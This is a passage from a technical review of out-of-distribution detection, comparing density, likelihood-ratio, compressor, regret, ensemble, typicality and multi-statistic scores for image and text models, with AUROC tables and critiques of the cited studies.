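The main experiments used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K as the normal data. The foreign images came from OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O is the most similar to the normal data. For each encoder, Ding and colleagues trained a small diffusion network on the normal features and computed the density with the probability-flow ODE. They used random directions to estimate the expansion along the ODE, because computing it exactly is slow. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

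They compared the density with two simpler scores that also need no labels for the normal data. The *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) score is the distance from an image's features to the k-th closest normal training example, here with k = 50. The *residual* score is the length of the part of z that lies outside the main directions in which normal features vary. This table gives the average AUROC over the four foreign sets:

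| Encoder | Trained with labels? | Density | k-NN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| Swin | yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| DeiT | yes | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| ResNet50d | yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| RepVGG | yes | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.842 |
| BiT | yes | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
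| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

Density is clearly the best method on ViT, matches k-NN on DINOv2, and ranks last on the other seven encoders. A version that also conditions on the encoder's predicted class reached 0.964 on ViT, compared with 0.962 for the best competing method that uses labels.

Ding and colleagues suggest that density does worse on convolutional networks (ResNet50d, RepVGG and BiT) because these produce more features, and the features have a lopsided distribution. *CORE* (2026) likewise found that the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, the other main type of image network, was larger for feature-based detectors than for any other kind. But the encoder's training evidently matters too, because the transformers DeiT and ViT have the same architecture and number of features, yet DeiT's density score is 0.123 lower.

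The reversal can also occur with learned features. On MAE features, the density score had an AUROC of only 0.414 against iNaturalist's images of plants and animals. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, so its features probably retain much of the detail that makes pixel densities unreliable.

How well density works on learned features can depend heavily on the encoder. In one medical test, the in-distribution images were tissue samples without tumours and the out-of-distribution images were samples with tumours. Density had an AUROC of 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on pathology images, but 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. With either encoder, the AUROCs of the three scores differed by no more than about 0.01.

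Ding and colleagues also varied the depth, learning rate and training time of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features, and found that models that fit the features better were better at detecting foreign images. The degraded Gaussian mixture had shown the opposite on ResNet-50 features. The results are compatible because a better fit improves detection only if it corrects errors that affect the ranking.

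### Similar and dissimilar foreign images

Järve and colleagues tested the idea with a variational diffusion model, which learns how much noise to add at each step as well as how to remove it. They trained it on the 512 features of a ResNet-18 classifier and compared it with six leading methods from OpenOOD, a standard suite of data sets and detectors. OpenOOD divides foreign sets into those similar and those dissimilar to the normal data. For CIFAR-10, the similar sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the dissimilar ones include digits and textures.

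| Normal | Foreign | Density | k-NN | Best of the six | Simple Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | dissimilar | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100 | dissimilar | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200 | similar | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.837 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200 | dissimilar | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.772 |

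The simple Gaussian treats the features as independent. The diffusion density comes fairly close to the leading methods on the two CIFAR sets, which is all that Järve and colleagues set out to show, but k-NN beats it in every row. On ImageNet-200, which contains 200 ImageNet categories, the diffusion density performs close to chance against similar images. Järve and colleagues suspect that the network was too small or poorly trained for so many categories. The simple Gaussian does better there, which supports this explanation.

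They take the gains over simpler models on CIFAR as a sign that better density estimates improve detection. But their mixture of 20 to 50 Gaussians, which should fit the features more closely than a single Gaussian, did worse in five of the six rows.

Järve and colleagues also scored images by log p(z_T) alone, where z_T is the noise the ODE ends at. This score omits the expansion term, so it is not the density of the features. It still did better than the full density on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, though slightly worse on CIFAR-100. In early flows trained on pixels, the noise term also did better than the full density. Using features therefore does not guarantee that the full density is a model's best score. The optimality theorem of Järve and colleagues would guarantee this only if the features of out-of-distribution images were uniformly distributed, and ResNet-18 is not trained to make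 them uniform.

### Foreign images with normal features

An encoder can also discard the difference that a detector needs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. This task does not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlap heavily. A detector based on distance to the normal classes had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs. A density model on the same features could not separate the overlapping images either, however accurate it was.

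To estimate how much information larger encoders lose, the same researchers trained a linear classifier on features of both normal and foreign images, although a real detector could not train on the foreign ones. Even with a very large DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 when separating ImageNet from similar new categories. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

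Features can also contain the right information mixed with too much other information. Using foreign examples to choose which directions in feature space to keep raised the distance-based AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, directions chosen for one foreign set made detection worse on others. Similarly, keeping the subject helps in the 101-value example only because the subject is what differs.

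Training the encoder on broader data reduces both problems, since a network that has learned to recognise dogs is less likely to confuse them with cats. But it also brings in knowledge from outside the normal data. Ding and colleagues' normal data had 1,000 categories, while the encoders they list as trained with labels used ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The training data for such encoders may include many images like the out-of-distribution ones, whereas a flow trained on CIFAR-10 pixels has only CIFAR-10 to learn from. Comparing pixel and feature densities therefore also means comparing models with different amounts of prior knowledge.

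### Is it the density or the features?

The simple distance scores are themselves rough density scores, as Järve and colleagues point out. The *Mahalanobis distance* of z from the mean μ of the normal features is defined by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ is their covariance matrix. The log density of a Gaussian with this mean and covariance is a constant minus d²/2, so both rank images in the same order. The k-NN distance works similarly, because the distance to the fiftieth neighbour is large where normal examples are sparse. Comparing "density" with "distance" thus mostly shows whether an elaborate density model improves on a crude one.

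Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted diffusion densities to CIFAR-10 features from three encoders, one of which, CLIP, learned to match images with captions. Each cell gives the AUROC of the density, then that of k-NN on the same encoder:

| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
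| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.569 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

k-NN does better in seven of the nine cells. The encoder largely determines which changes the density detects. On DINOv2, it recognises new categories but barely notices blur, noise and other corruptions, while on ResNet-50 it does the reverse. Bhuyan counts the 0.569 as a failure, but someone who wants to reject new subjects and accept changes in appearance might prefer it. Bhuyan attributes it to DINOv2's insensitivity to corruption. That cannot be the whole explanation, because k-NN reaches 0.867 on the same features, so they still contain information that the density score misses.

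Bhuyan also fitted each model twice, once to the raw features and once to features rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling multiplies every density by the same constant, so exact densities would rank the images the same way in both cases. Yet on ResNet-50, the AUROC for corrupted images was 0.926 with raw features and 0.981 with rescaled ones. The difference must come from errors in fitting or computing the densities, so such errors are still a problem in feature space.

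No encoder detected every kind of change, so Bhuyan combined all three, flagging an image if it was sufficiently unusual under any one of them. This gave AUROCs of at least 0.94 in all three columns. But with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the combination reached only 0.806 against SVHN, compared with 0.881 for k-NN on DINOv2 alone.

Barkley and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the features matter more than the detector. They used image and text encoders without further training and compared two detectors, the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean and a diffusion-based score. The diffusion-based score is not a plain density score, because it uses the slope and curvature of the log density to judge how typical an input is. On text, neither detector was consistently better with BERT, an older language model. With the much larger Qwen3-4B, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.003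 on both tests.

For images, they used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. With ImageNet-200 as the normal data, and the same similar foreign sets on which Järve and colleagues' density had scored 0.522, the average AUROCs were:

| DINOv3 encoder | Mahalanobis | Diffusion-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Medium | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Replacing the small encoder with the large one raised the Mahalanobis score by 0.18, whereas switching detectors on the large encoder changed the result by only 0.005. A single Gaussian is one of the simplest density models, so most of the improvement over pixels comes from the encoder.

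## Does comparing several models on the same input help?

A good encoder removes the patterns that most images share. Another way to remove them is to leave the image as it is, score it with two models and subtract one log density from the other. If both densities contain the same factor c(x), it cancels:

log [c(x) · m(x)] − log [c(x) · b(x)] = log m(x) − log b(x)

Any factor that depends only on x cancels in the ratio of two models' densities at x. This includes the factor introduced by a change of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density thresholds does not apply to the ratio. The ratio is also what the likelihood principle treats as evidence about the source of x.

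The difficulty is choosing b, the *background model*, which stands for "some other source". If b were the true distribution of foreign inputs, the ratio would be the best possible test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* calls any substitute for that distribution an "OOD proxy" and argues that existing ratio methods differ mainly in how they construct it. On this view, a ratio is the principled detector rather than a repair to a density threshold, which is the special case where b is constant. The lemma does support using a ratio, but its guarantee doesn't hold if the ratio built with the proxy ranks inputs differently from the true ratio.

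### A background model trained on corrupted data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that every input has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently. In a picture of a shirt, the background is the black area around it. They train two copies of the same network, one on normal data and one on a corrupted version, in which they replace each value with a random one with probability μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Corruption destroys the shape of the shirt but leaves the area around it mostly black. If both networks predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels:

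log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ₀) ≈ log p(x_S|θ) − log p(x_S|θ₀)

where θ₀ are the parameters of the background model. A low value marks the input as foreign.

The cancellation is only approximate. With μ = 0.1, about a tenth of the black pixels in the corrupted images have another value, so a well-calibrated background model gives black a probability of at most about 0.9. Each perfectly predictable pixel still adds about 0.15 bits to the ratio.

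The method nevertheless greatly improved detection. The image models were PixelCNN++ networks:

| Normal | Foreign | AUROC of density | AUROC of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

In the clothing and digit images, the log density correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Pixel-by-pixel maps showed that the black areas contributed most to the density, while the objects contributed most to the ratio.

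The bacterial test is closer to a real use, because a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will be given DNA from kinds that were undiscovered when it was trained. Ren and colleagues cut genomes into sequences of 250 letters and trained a network to predict each letter from the ones before it. The normal data came from 10 genera and the foreign data from 60 others. Density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria, whereas the ratio was roughly independent of it. The ratio scored 0.755, the best result in the comparison, ahead of 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, but it still puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

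### A file compressor as the background model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second network. They compress each image without loss, using an ordinary format such as PNG, and subtract the compressed length L(x) from the number of bits the image takes under the model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x|θ) − L(x)

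A high score marks the image as out-of-distribution. The score is a likelihood ratio because a compressor implicitly assigns probabilities. Only a few images can have very short files, so a file of L(x) bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L(x)).

They use compressed length as an estimate of an image's complexity. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute it in general, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Images with shorter compressed lengths tended to have higher density, and for models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed length and log density was between −0.90 and −0.96. Ranking images by file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, compared with 0.083 for Glow's density. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which makes it simpler,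 its density rose steadily.

To show the effect of the subtraction, the example below uses the average Glow code lengths for CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers from the earlier experiments, together with invented compressed lengths.

| | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Bits under the model | 10,641 | 7,339 |
| Bits with compressor A | 13,400 | 8,200 |
| Score with A | −2,759 | −861 |
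| Bits with compressor B | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| Score with B | −3,359 | −3,661 |

Before the subtraction, the house number looks more normal than the photograph because the model needs 3,302 fewer bits for it. To correct the order, the compressor must save more than 3,302 bits on the house number relative to the photograph. Compressor A does this, which gives the house number the higher score. The order stays wrong with compressor B because it doesn't shorten the simple house number image enough.

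Both scores with compressor A are negative because the model encodes both images in fewer bits than the compressor does. One decision rule suggested by Serrà and colleagues flags an image if S is above zero, so it would accept both. Setting the threshold from the scores of normal images avoids this problem.

The choice of compressor matters in their real tests too. These are the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with three lossless formats:

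| Foreign | Density | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |

With FashionMNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the foreign data, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

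Some of these figures overstate the method's performance, because the normal images in the comparison were Glow's training images. CIFAR-10 test images are in-distribution, so their AUROC should be 0.5, but with FLIF it was 0.618. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects a difference between training images and new images of any kind.

Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models detect out-of-distribution inputs better. When they double the number of steps in each block of Glow, the AUROC against SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950. They label all these results as using PNG, but their comparison of compressors gives the large model 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The other out-of-distribution datasets show the same pattern, so the improvement probably comes from the change of compressor rather than model size.

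*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied the idea to diffusion models. It found that an image's complexity strongly affects the terms of the density bound that come from low-noise steps, and proposed a ratio that corrects for this.

### A poor guess reverses the ranking

The Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how sensitive a ratio can be to the background model. Normal data have a spread of 1, and suppose the background model is a Gaussian with the same centre and spread s. Then

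log p_in(x) − log b(x) = constant − ½(1 − 1/s²) · ‖x‖²

If s is 0.9, the ratio rises with distance from the centre. It detects a foreign source with spread 0.5 almost perfectly, but rates one with spread 2 as more normal than the normal data. If s is 1.1, both results reverse. The background model's spread has to differ from the normal data's in the same direction as the foreign source's does, but it doesn't have to match the foreign source's closely. An equal mixture of the two background models would detect both sources, but whoever builds it has to think of both in advance.

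A background model that works on digits can do worse than guessing on letters, as Ren and colleagues' tuning experiments show. For the clothing model, they chose μ and the strength of a penalty on large network weights by testing nine combinations on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and got AUROCs from 0.358 to 0.798. They also tried tuning without foreign images, using clothing pictures with 2 percent of their pixels changed as stand-ins. The combination this selected had an AUROC of 0.958 against MNIST digits but 0.414 against NotMNIST letters.

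In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) also found that methods that train on perturbed inputs as artificial outliers fail on some out-of-distribution datasets. They instead proposed a likelihood-ratio statistic computed from a single model.

### Refitting a VAE to one image

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, measure how much better a model could describe an image if it were adjusted to that image alone. An image like the training data should gain little, because training has already fitted the model to similar images, while one unlike the training data should gain more.

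The *likelihood regret* method uses a VAE to detect out-of-distribution images. It first computes the usual lower bound on an image's log density. It then keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder for a number of optimisation steps to raise the bound for that image. The likelihood regret is the increase in the bound, and a high value marks the image as out-of-distribution.

Despite the name, the density p(x|θ) does not change, because the decoder and the distribution of codes determine it. Only the bound rises. The bound equals log p(x|θ) minus the divergence of the encoder's distribution over codes, q, from the model's true posterior, so the density cancels:

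regret(x) = KL(q_before ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q_after ‖ p(z|x))

Regret thus measures how poorly the trained encoder's codes suit this image. Xiao and colleagues estimate the two bounds by sampling codes. With unlimited samples, both estimates would approach log p(x|θ), so the regret would approach zero.

They also tried refitting the decoder along with the encoder, which does change the density, and the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST fell from 0.988 to 0.124. A flexible decoder can fit almost any single image, so the gain from refitting no longer shows whether the image is out-of-distribution. Any rival hypothesis chosen after seeing the input has this weakness. Refitting only the encoder limits the choice, since the fixed decoder must still produce the image from a short code.

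They compared regret with the two earlier ratios on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign | Density | Corrupted-data ratio | PNG score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

The corrupted-data ratio had an AUROC of 0.930 against SVHN with PixelCNN++, but only 0.265 with the VAE. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a VAE's small latent code smooths out the background, so the ratio's two models no longer differ usefully from pixel to pixel. The PNG score overcorrects for noise with the VAE, because the gap in average code length between noise and photographs was only about a third as wide as under Glow. Noise hardly compresses, so subtracting its large PNG file size makes it look more normal than a photograph.

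Regret has no such reversal in these tests, but it is not the best score in every row and is far from perfect on faces. It takes up to about 0.3 seconds per image because each needs its own optimisation.

### Comparing the levels of one model

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, z₁ to z_L. The lowest layer, z₁, mostly records details such as edges, and higher layers record more of what the image shows. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, found that a model trained on clothing reconstructs digits well because the details it has learned suit both. Their score measures how much worse the description becomes when the model has to guess the details:

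1. Encode the image in all layers and compute the usual bound, ℒ.
2. Keep only the codes above layer k, and draw the lower ones from the model's own predictions given the higher ones. This gives a second bound, ℒ^{>k}.
3. Subtract the second bound from the first. A large difference marks the image as foreign.

For a picture of a shirt, the higher codes lead the model to add plausible shirt details, but for a digit it tends to add clothing details, which fit badly. With k = 1, the score for clothing worsened by 0.056 bits per dimension, from 0.420 to 0.476, while the score for digits worsened by 0.284, from 0.317 to 0.601. Digits scored better than clothing under both the first bound and the density, but their score worsened about five times as much.

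Both bounds equal log p(x|θ) minus a divergence, so the density cancels in their difference as well. Havtorn and colleagues call the score a likelihood ratio, but it compares two approximations to one model's density rather than two hypotheses about where the image came from.

The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST was 0.268 with the usual bound and 0.984 with the best version of the new score. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a deeper, ten-layer model reached 0.891. But Havtorn and colleagues report results for the k that worked best on each foreign set. With the ten-layer model and k = 1, the average loss is 5.28 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 4.27 for SVHN, which is the wrong order. With k = 2, the averages are 16.24 and 22.75, which is the right order. For practical use, they propose computing the score at every level and flagging an image if any score is far from its normal range.

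They describe the method as free of assumptions about foreign data, unlike background models and compressors, which encode prior knowledge. But they acknowledge that it assumes foreign images differ in high-level features, and would probably fail if the difference were in low-level statistics. That is also an assumption about foreign data, though a broader one than choosing PNG as the compressor.

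### Penalising disagreement between models

An ensemble method trains several models on the same normal data and compares their densities for one input. Where the training data are plentiful, the models should agree. Elsewhere, they may differ. Choi and colleagues score an input by

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x|θᵢ) − variance of log p(x|θᵢ)

over five models with different random starting values. The name comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, and a low score marks the input as foreign. A factor that depends only on x cancels from the variance, because it shifts all five log densities equally, but it remains in the mean. WAIC therefore inherits the density's dependence on the choice of scale.

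In a simple test with ten Gaussians fitted to slightly different samples, WAIC was highest at the centre, as density is, so Choi and colleagues did not expect it to work on the house numbers in SVHN. Yet with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 1.000. They found that the distance of an image from the centre of the noise distribution varied more between models for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs.

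Ren and colleagues could not reproduce this success with five PixelCNN++ models. WAIC had an AUROC of 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. On average, their models gave SVHN's house numbers a log density about 2,240 nats higher than CIFAR-10's photographs. For WAIC to offset that gap, the variance between models has to be larger for house numbers by about the same amount, which requires a standard deviation of at least 47 nats. The method does not ensure that independently trained networks differ this much, which depends on the architecture and on chance in training.

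*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the separately trained models with samples from a posterior distribution over the decoder's parameters, then applies information-theoretic measures of how those samples behave on an input x. A measure that used only the ratios between the sampled parameters' densities for x would depend on x only through its likelihood function. Of these methods, it would be the closest to using evidence as the likelihood principle defines it. However, it would show which parameter values x supports, and an out-of-distribution input need not support any of them strongly.

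### Fine-tuned and base language models

Developers first train a large language model, the base model, to predict text of every kind, and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower collection. The base model was trained on so much text that it can serve as the background model, standing for "some other source". Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, proposed using the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text to detect out-of-distribution text. Anyone who can download both models can compute this ratio without further training.

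Suppose a model fine-tuned on medical questions needs 60 bits to encode a question about a drug dose, and the base model needs 75. For a short question about the capital of France, the fine-tuned model needs 22 bits and the base model 18. By density alone, the geography question looks more normal, mainly because it is short and uses common words. The likelihood ratio favours the fine-tuned model by 15 bits for the medical question and the base model by 4 bits for the geography question.

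Zhang judged the ratio effective after testing it on foreign texts close to and far from the normal data, on spam, and on questions outside a question-answering system's specialty. The base model is a more realistic guess about foreign text than corrupted data, but it is still a guess. It would help less with foreign text that it predicts badly, such as a language missing from its training data.

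### Current standing

Bomatter and colleagues (2026) think that ratios and related corrections partly alleviate the failure on pairs like CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They object that these methods require a compressor suited to the kind of data, several trained networks, or an optimisation for every input. They also say that background models need foreign training data. That isn't true of Ren and colleagues' model, which they trained on corrupted normal data, although they found its best settings by testing on foreign images.

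The benchmark results support a cautious reading because most of the large gains are on FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the out-of-distribution images are simpler and the detector needs to correct for that. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, whose faces are closer to CIFAR-10 photographs in complexity, the best AUROCs above, apart from WAIC's, were 0.863 for a compressor with Glow and 0.714 for regret with a VAE. Choi and colleagues reported 0.997 for WAIC on that pair, but WAIC failed with PixelCNN++, so it is hard to rely on that result for another model.

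## Can a density be judged against the densities the model usually gives?

A detector can work without a second model by comparing an input's density with the densities the trained model gives to normal inputs. Under Glow, few CIFAR-10 photographs have a density as high as that of an average house number. A detector that rejects densities too far above or below the average might therefore catch the house numbers that a one-sided threshold accepts.

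### The typicality test

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether a batch of M inputs lies in the model's typical set, where the negative log density is close to its average:

1. Average −log p(x|θ) over the training images. The result, Ĥ, is an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Take normal images that the model did not see in training and draw 50 batches of M images from them, with replacement. Statisticians call this resampling the *bootstrap*.
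3. For each batch, compute the distance between its average score and Ĥ:

   ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m|θ) − Ĥ |

4. Set the threshold so that 99 percent of these distances fall below it.
5. Compute ε̂ for the new batch, and flag the whole batch if it exceeds the threshold.

Step 1 departs from the definition of the typical set by averaging over the training data, because a model's entropy is an average over its own samples. Using samples instead usually made detection worse. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged every batch of 25 NotMNIST letters when it used training data and none when it used samples. So in practice the test compares new images with the training images more than with the model's samples.

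The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged. It also flagged between 0 and 5 percent of normal batches.

| Model and normal data | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
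| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### Why single images are harder

The scores of normal and foreign images overlap, but averaging scores over a batch reduces the overlap because it narrows both distributions without moving their centres. If both sets of log densities are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the foreign mean is 1 higher, a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate detects 6 percent of single foreign images, 12 percent of pairs, 72 percent of batches of 10 and 99 percent of batches of 25. Glow's results for clothing against letters follow nearly the same pattern.

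Batches help only if all the images in a batch are known to share a source. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues object that a practical detector has to judge inputs one at a time. They scored single images by their distance from Ĥ. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.870 against SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the density itself.

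Larger batches do not help if the two sets of images have the same average density. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of densities, so the test flagged letters no more often than normal images. With a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average density closer to the training average than the test faces did, so no threshold on this distance could reject the photographs as a set and accept the faces.

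A foreign source can also look more typical than the normal one. If both sets of scores have the same centre but the foreign scores vary half as much, a foreign image is farther from the centre than a normal one in only 30 percent of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.30. Bomatter and colleagues observed a milder case with their continuous flow. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.790 against SVHN but 0.421 against CelebA, whose densities were more concentrated.

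The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect such a difference in spread because it compares whole distributions instead of averages. Nalisnick and colleagues tried it on the ImageNet model with batches of 25 CIFAR-10 photographs, and it flagged 89 percent of the batches, compared with 74 percent for the typicality test. However, it never flagged a batch of two for any pair of data sets.

### Several statistics at once

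Some of the overlap arises because a flow's log density is the sum of a noise term and a stretching term. For example, a normal image might have terms of −4,000 and −3,000, and a foreign image −4,500 and −2,500. Both have a log density of −7,000, although each of the foreign image's terms may be very unusual.

*Density of states estimation* (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, keeps the terms separate. For Glow, it records the log density and its two terms for each training image. It then estimates how common each value is among the training images and flags an image whose values are rare. For a VAE, it uses five statistics, including the reconstruction and divergence terms of the lower bound. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts the configurations of a system that share some property, such as energy.

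One version of DoSE fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each statistic (a *kernel density estimate*) and adds up the logarithms of the three estimated densities. This treats the statistics as independent, although one is the sum of the other two. Another version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training images in the joint space of all three. The AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 were:

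| Foreign images | Density | Typicality | DoSE, separate curves | DoSE, joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |

DoSE helped much less with the continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues. The version with separate curves had an AUROC of 0.802 against SVHN and 0.432 against CelebA, barely better than the typicality test. DoSE's success therefore depends on how a particular flow divides the density between the two terms. DoSE is still a density detector, but in a space of three numbers rather than 3,072, so it works only if the sources still differ in those three numbers.

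### Combining two p-values

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, pair typicality with a statistic that C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, the *score statistic*:

S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g, where g = ∇_θ log p(x|θ)

The vector g shows how strongly and in which direction further training on the image x would move the trained parameters. The matrix I is the Fisher information matrix. It is far too large to invert for a deep network, so Bergamin and colleagues either keep only an estimate of its diagonal or replace it with the identity matrix.

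Unlike the density, g depends on x only through its likelihood function, because differentiating with respect to θ removes the factor h(x) and any factor that a change of coordinates introduces. But the test still judges S by comparing it with its values for other images.

For each statistic, the p-value is the share of held-out normal images with a value at least as large. Fisher's method combines the two:

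X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the image is normal and the statistics are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 8 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level, combine to one of 3.9 percent.

Bergamin and colleagues use a high-dimensional Gaussian to show why the typicality and score tests complement each other. The model has the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and its only parameters are the means. An input exactly at the centre has a score statistic of 0, the lowest possible value, so only the typicality test flags it. The typicality test fails on two inputs from a foreign source that makes every value positive but otherwise keeps the Gaussian's shape, because their distances from the centre are ordinary. The score statistic for a pair is the squared length of the sum of its two inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, it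 averages 6,144 for pairs drawn from the model, with a standard deviation of 157, and 10,055 for foreign pairs, so the score test detects them. Neither test detects a single all-positive input, because with one input both statistics depend only on the distance from the centre.

These are some of the AUROCs for single images:

| Model | Normal / foreign | Density | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
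|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.197 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.155 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

The combination usually does a little better, but a statistic that fails can make it worse, as in the second row. Results also vary between training runs. A second Glow model, trained with a different optimisation algorithm, fitted the clothing images about as well but had a typicality AUROC of 0.699 on that pair, compared with 0.481 for the first.

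### Errors along a diffusion trajectory

A diffusion model provides many more statistics, because it can denoise an image at every noise level. The usual bound on its log density combines the squared errors from all levels into one number. DISC, the method in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keeps the levels separate. At each level it adds noise to the image, denoises it, and compares the result with the original by squared error, similarity of structure, similarity in a trained network's features, the stability of the network's internal responses, and differences in texture and frequency. An *isolation forest* then scores the resulting list of numbers. This algorithm flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the normal data.

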